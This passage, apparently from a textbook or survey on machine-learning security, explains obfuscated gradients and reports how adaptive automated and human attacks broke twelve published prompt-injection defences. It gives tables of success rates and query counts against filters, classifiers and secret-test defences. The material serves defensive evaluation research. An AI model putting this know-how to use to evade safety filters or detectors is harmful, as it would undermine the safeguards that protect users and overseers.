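Defences for image classifiers had the same problem earlier. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, then testing the result on the real defence.

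Such a defence has obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three kinds. Gradients can be missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. They can be random because the defence alters each input at random, and the attacker can then average over many draws. They can also explode or vanish after passing through many repeated computations.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Those seven had looked strong because researchers had tested them with attacks that the defences happened to disable.

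The work also listed warning signs, and some researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases. A checklist can expose a bad evaluation, but a defence still needs to be tested with an attack built for it.

An overconfident text classifier can stall a word-swapping search in a similar way. Wang and Lin cite Raina and colleagues, who call this an illusion of robustness.

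### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published language-model defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

In the table, the fixed-attack rates for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from their developers. Nasr and colleagues measured the other fixed-attack rates on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using AgentDojo's standard attack. The adaptive rates are for automated attacks.

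| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on known attacks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on known attacks | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on known attacks | 2% | 96% |
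| Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text (Google's own system) | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a hidden instruction still works | near 0% | 100% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request | 0% | 89% |

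These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tasks and attacks differed. The attack on Data Sentinel got past the detector every time, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

MELON and Data Sentinel rely on keeping a test secret from the attacker. Secrecy gave MELON some protection, but not much. On Llama 3.3, the search-based attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

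Human attackers did even better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had only one run at it. But the best single participant to attempt all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

Three of the 12 defences retrain the model. They failed because they trained on attacks collected or computed in advance, whereas the adversarial training that works on images generates new attacks against the current model at every step.

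Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction can't add an action to a finished plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a document before it knows what to do next.

### What a breakable layer is worth

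Jain and colleagues argue that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Searching for an adversarial string takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, five to six orders of magnitude more than an attack on an image classifier. They therefore propose judging a defence by how much computation it adds to an attack. They also regard secret weights and filters as normal in commercial systems.

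Nasr and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. But they agree that detectors are a useful but limited layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

How much a defensive layer helps depends partly on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and a filter reduces this to 1%. An attacker with unlimited attempts then needs about 100 on average instead of 10, which is a small obstacle if the attempts are automated. If the provider closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 88% to 18%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure, or practises on a private copy of the system, will do better.

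Nasr and colleagues counted the queries their search needed before its first success, though they did not set out to measure effort. The second column below gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini | Median queries, Gemini | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
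| Spotlighting | 75% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 58% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

PIGuard made Gemini the hardest to attack, multiplying the median number of queries by about 3.5, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. PromptGuard raised the median from 13 to 21 and barely affected ordinary use. The choice of model mattered more than most of the filters, since attacking GPT-5 Mini with no defence took more queries than attacking Gemini with any of them.

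The medians understate the added effort because they leave out scenarios where the search failed after 800 queries. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, for example, the median rose only from 58 to 73.5 queries, but the success rate fell from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break many of the remaining cases.

Results from the human competition are less consistent. In the one task used to test MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning fell from 11.1% without MELON to 0.4% with it. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so differences in the participants' skill and practice probably explain much of these increases.

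These query counts come from 2025 models. Kawasaki and Lee's 2026 results show how well detectors recognise existing attacks, but not how many attempts an attacker would need to evade a detector.
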